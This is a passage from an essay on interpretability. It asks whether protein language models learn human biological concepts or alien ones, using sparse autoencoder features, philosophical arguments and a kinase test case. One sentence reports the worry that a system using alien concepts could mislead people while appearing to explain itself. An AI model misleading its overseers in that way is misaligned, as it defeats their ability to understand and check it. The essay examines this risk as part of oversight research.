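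The features without a label are far more informative. If nearly all concepts are shared, 7,500 of the 8,000 features left after labelling 2,000 are familiar (94%), but if many are alien, only 2,000 are (25%). Each randomly chosen unlabelled feature that a specialist can explain therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "nearly all shared" by 3.75, and five in a row would multiply them by more than 700. Each one the specialist can't explain would divide the odds by 12.

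In practice, the test would be less decisive. The specialist may fail to explain a feature because it is an artifact of the SAE. People can also find a plausible story for almost any pattern, so the specialist's explanation would have to predict where the feature activates in new proteins. Simon and Zou came close to this design when they tested 1,200 randomly chosen features, but they used a language model instead of a specialist.

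### Three reasons to expect alien concepts later

Even if specialists could explain every feature in today's models, the worry might still apply to more capable ones, because Olah's curve turns down only beyond human-level performance. "Human-level" also has no clear meaning for filling in hidden residues, so nobody can say where ESM-2 or Evo 2 lies on the curve.

Del Rivo's essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to expect the downturn. First, there may be many ways to divide up reality, and human needs and brains may have led people to one of them. Second, there may be better concepts than the ones people have for hard tasks such as answering scientific questions. Third, the world may be very different from how people picture it, in which case a system that models the world more accurately will move away from that picture.

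The essay also describes concepts that people invent for a particular purpose, such as the pawn, which nobody would need without chess. A protein model is trained to predict residues. That task might require a concept such as "sequence from a heavily sampled group of bacteria", which improves the model's predictions but would hardly interest a biologist studying how proteins work.

According to the essay, alien concepts would matter for safety because a system that used them could mislead people more easily, even when it appeared to be explaining itself.

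The first and third reasons conflict, as Del Rivo recognizes. If reality can be divided in many equally good ways, it exerts little pressure towards any one of them. But if it exerts strong pressure towards one division, scientists have been under that pressure too, and in some fields they may already have found it. This is the natural abstraction hypothesis again, and it is the best general reply to the essay.

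A more specific reply draws on the essay's contrast between everyday concepts such as "dog" and theoretical ones. The helix is a theoretical concept, but it has lasted more like "dog", since biologists have kept it since 1951 while learning vastly more about proteins. A more capable protein model might divide helices into finer types and still keep the general concept. The reply is weaker where biologists' own concepts are still changing, such as those for the parts of the genome that don't code for protein.

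The essay also notes that new concepts take computing resources to develop and may be slower to use, as quantum mechanics would be for calculating a cannonball's path. It predicts that this will matter less as systems become more powerful. But a powerful system also has harder problems to work on, so familiar summaries that need little computation may stay useful.

### Proxies that work within limits

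Step 3 assumes that networks have concepts, which Boge doubts. Boge adopts a modest definition, on which a concept is a fairly stable but revisable representation that its owner can combine with others. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat may have concepts in this sense. Boge thinks today's networks have only functional concept proxies, which play the same causal role as a concept in every task within some set but fail to play it in at least one task outside the set.

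One of Boge's examples comes from particle physics. Chang and others trained a network to recognize simulated collisions that involved a hypothetical particle. They then removed the information about the particle's mass by weighting the collisions so that every mass was equally common. If 100 collisions have one mass and 20 have another, weights of 0.01 and 0.05 give each mass a total of 1. In one version of the simulated physics, the network then did no better than guessing. In another, this happened only after the researchers also evened out a quantity related to the angles at which electrons and positrons fly off.

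The network had evidently used information about mass. Boge nevertheless finds it implausible that the network had the concept of mass, because it had nothing corresponding to "particle" or "decay" to connect that concept with. A physicist who has the concept can use it in problems unrelated to sorting collisions.

Proxies lead to what Boge calls the "Actually Smart Hans" problem. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Engineers use the name for networks that succeed by exploiting accidental features of their data. Boge worries about the opposite case, in which a network succeeds by finding features that hold generally but for which no human has a concept. Researchers would then have accurate predictions and no understanding of them. Boge argues that SciNet does little to ease this worry, since researchers could identify the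 spring constant in a neuron only because they already knew which quantities to plot it against. People also can't learn what a network has found if it has only proxies.

This view changes the wording of step 3 more than its substance, since alien proxies would be as hard to interpret as alien concepts. But Boge calls the problem contingent, and the proxies in these examples all correspond to quantities physicists already knew. Even the double pendulum's two unidentified variables may be mixtures of known ones.

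For someone overseeing a model, the difference between a concept and a proxy also depends on where the proxy fails. ESM-2's proxy for "contact" works on most natural proteins but apparently fails on a myoglobin with two helices missing. A biologist can understand that failure and allow for it. A proxy may be good enough for oversight if we know where it fails, but finding that out takes experiments beyond probing and labelling.

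### Concepts that people don't use

Freiesleben is more willing to credit networks with concepts and sets two conditions. Part of a network represents a concept if it activates for instances of the concept, and if removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. Parts of a trained image classifier often work well in new tasks, so they must capture something general. But tiny changes to a picture can fool a classifier, as with the apple mistaken for a toaster. Some of the features behind such errors are reliable on ordinary pictures. A fine texture may be a good sign of a sweater, for example, although people ignore it. Freiesleben speculates that the useful concepts people don't use probably far outnumber the ones they do.

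Boge takes the same errors to show that a classifier fooled by a few pixels has a fragile statistical pattern and no concept, human or otherwise. If a police officer failed to recognize a fugitive who had put on a little make-up, we would conclude that the officer was bad at recognizing faces, not that the officer had alien concepts. This argument is weaker for textures that predict the right answer across many pictures, and Boge accepts that some of these may be scientifically valuable.

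Most of Freiesleben's evidence also comes from classifiers that learned from labelled pictures, and Freiesleben expects networks trained without labels to be more promising. The matches in protein models are in fact closer than the ones Freiesleben criticizes. One well-known study of image classifiers counted a neuron as a detector if its active region overlapped with the labelled region by just 4%, and its best examples reached only about 30%. Overlap here is the shared area divided by the combined area, which converts to an F1 score as follows:

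F1 = 2 · overlap / (1 + overlap).

The threshold of 4% is an F1 of 0.08, and 30% is 0.46, so even the best examples would have missed Simon and Zou's threshold of 0.5. (The comparison is rough, because Simon and Zou calculated recall more generously.)

People may be able to grasp a concept that they don't use. For example, anyone can learn to look at a sweater's texture once somebody points it out. Freiesleben leaves open whether people could understand the non-human concepts in networks, so this conclusion supports a version of step 3 but not step 4.

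### What examples leave open

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, questions even the matches to familiar concepts. Researchers identify a concept by looking at examples that activate part of a network, but any limited set of examples fits more than one concept. Where people see an airplane, a classifier may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. A fixed list of labels makes this worse, because the concept the network uses may not be on the list, and then even the best match is wrong.

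As a remedy, Räz suggests using several methods with different weaknesses, since a concept's identification is more credible if they all point to it. Räz also suggests using artificial datasets to separate properties that normally occur together. Proteins are well suited to this because a researcher can change a single residue without changing the others, and evolution has already produced many proteins that have one such property without the other.

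### Is a kinase feature the concept of a kinase?

Simon and Zou's three features for parts of the kinase domain show what such a test would involve. Each feature is strongly active on the proteins that most activate the other two. Does a model with these features have the concept of a kinase?

*KinFams*, a classification of protein kinases, describes them by their activity, the transfer of phosphate. A feature that activates on kinase sites could be tracking this activity, but it could also be tracking the characteristic fold of one kinase family or a short pattern around a catalytic residue.

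Pseudokinases separate these possibilities because they have the kinase fold but lack at least one of three residues that normally make catalysis possible. According to the review *Black Sheep*, one of these residues positions ATP, another is crucial for transferring the phosphate, and the third binds magnesium. A few pseudokinases are active anyway. Kinases from unrelated families provide a second test. *A comprehensive update of the sequence and structure classification of kinases* (Cheek, Ginalski and colleagues, 2005) classifies more than 59,000 sequences into 25 families of related proteins, and these families fall into several groups with different folds.

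| What the feature tracks | Typical kinase | Pseudokinase | Kinase from an unrelated family | Typical kinase with a key residue mutated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphate transfer | on | usually off | on | off |
| The fold of one family | on | on | off | on |
| A pattern around the key residue | on | off if that residue is missing | usually off | off |

Most cases in an ordinary database comparison fall in the first column, where all three kinds of feature look the same. *There's more to death than life* reports about 550 human protein kinases, of which roughly 10% are pseudokinases. A feature that detected only the fold would activate on all 550, of which about 495 are catalytically active. It would therefore seem to be an excellent detector of activity in this family, with a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.95, even though it doesn't track activity.

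Experiments on other models suggest that this risk is real. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four models that predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. They replaced every residue in the ATP-binding site of the kinase CDK2 with glycine, the smallest amino acid. All four models still placed ATP in the site in much the same way, although the side chains that had held it were gone. When the researchers filled the site with bulky phenylalanines instead, two of the models still put ATP entirely inside it.

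The CDK2 structure had been in the models' training data, so the team repeated the test on a structure outside that data, the kinase MEK1 with an inhibitor. Three of the four models kept the inhibitor close to its original position after each kind of change. In a wider test of AlphaFold3 on 285 complexes, more than half of the correctly predicted small molecules stayed in place after the researchers disrupted the site.

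*Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* describes a similar error for the kinase PI3Kα. The drug zovegalisib binds in a separate pocket, but every model tested placed it in the ATP site, about 16 ångströms away, while predicting the overall fold correctly.

These experiments examined predictions rather than internal features, and unlike ESM-2, the models learned from structures. Still, the errors are what one would expect from models that represent where small molecules usually sit in kinases much more clearly than what makes a site able to hold them. A feature labelled "ATP-binding site" in such a model could fit its label on every natural kinase without representing binding.

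In Boge's terms, a fold detector would be a proxy for "active kinase" that works on ordinary kinases and fails on pseudokinases. It also illustrates Räz's point that typical examples don't settle which concept a feature represents. Freiesleben's second condition would require removing the feature and checking whether the model's predictions at kinase sites get worse, but even this test wouldn't separate fold from activity without unusual proteins such as pseudokinases.

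Each row of the table is nevertheless a concept that biologists have. Biologists disagree about what the word "kinase" covers, since the count of 550 includes pseudokinases, which they group with the others by fold and ancestry. A feature can therefore have the wrong label and still match a familiar concept. A feature whose behaviour fit no row or combination of rows would be worrying. Evo 2's prophage feature, which Lindsey and colleagues found unreliable in some genomes, comes somewhat closer to this, but it probably responds to mobile DNA in general, which is also a familiar concept.

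### Teaching an unfamiliar concept

Step 4 would fail if people could learn the concepts they lack. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) accept that AI systems could represent things that no human language can currently express, but argue that people could still find ways to communicate with these systems. In one of their examples, lifespans in a community are falling, and an AI system searches medical, weather, crime and traffic records for the cause. It finds a factor that fits no existing category such as "disease" and is shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure.

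Cappelen and Dever describe two ways to respond to an alien concept. Bridging means finding the closest human concept, or the part of the alien concept that overlaps with a human one. Integration means acquiring the alien concept, perhaps by studying examples until one can apply it. Inventing a word for the concept isn't enough. If "gloobish" just means whatever the system picks out when its red light flashes, people who use the word still don't know what they are talking about. A biologist who can only say "whatever activates feature 5,000" is in the same position.

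SAE features should be among the easier concepts for people to learn. Cappelen and Dever point out that learning is simpler when people know what kind of concept they are dealing with, and people know this about a feature, which sorts residues or bases into those that activate it and those that don't. Their harder case is a system that makes maps and keeps changing how it draws them until nobody can recognize the results as maps. A concept spread along a curve in activation space, like the tree of life in Evo 2, would be harder to teach than a single feature if biologists didn't already have it.

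It is somewhat encouraging that students now quickly learn concepts that were once unknown to everyone, such as the helix, the exon and the energy level. But the people who formed those concepts could explain them, whereas researchers would first have to work out a network's concept from its activations. They could then teach it to biologists and test whether the teaching had worked by asking them to predict where the feature activates in unfamiliar proteins and which mutations would switch it off.

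Recognizing every feature would not be enough to understand what the model has learned about proteins. Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that probes and interventions can show that a network uses a piece of information without giving people a representation they can reason with. Kieval proposes building scientific theory into the network's design so that its parts have a meaning from the start. SciNet's fixed weekly step did something similar. But familiar concepts found in such a network come more from its designers.

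The number of unfamiliar concepts may be a bigger obstacle than their strangeness. Boge doubts that interpretability methods will be enough when explaining a network's success requires many complex new concepts. In the invented dictionary with 6,000 alien features, a specialist who needed two hours to learn each one would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Even though each concept could be taught, nobody could learn them all in time to decide whether the model was safe to release.
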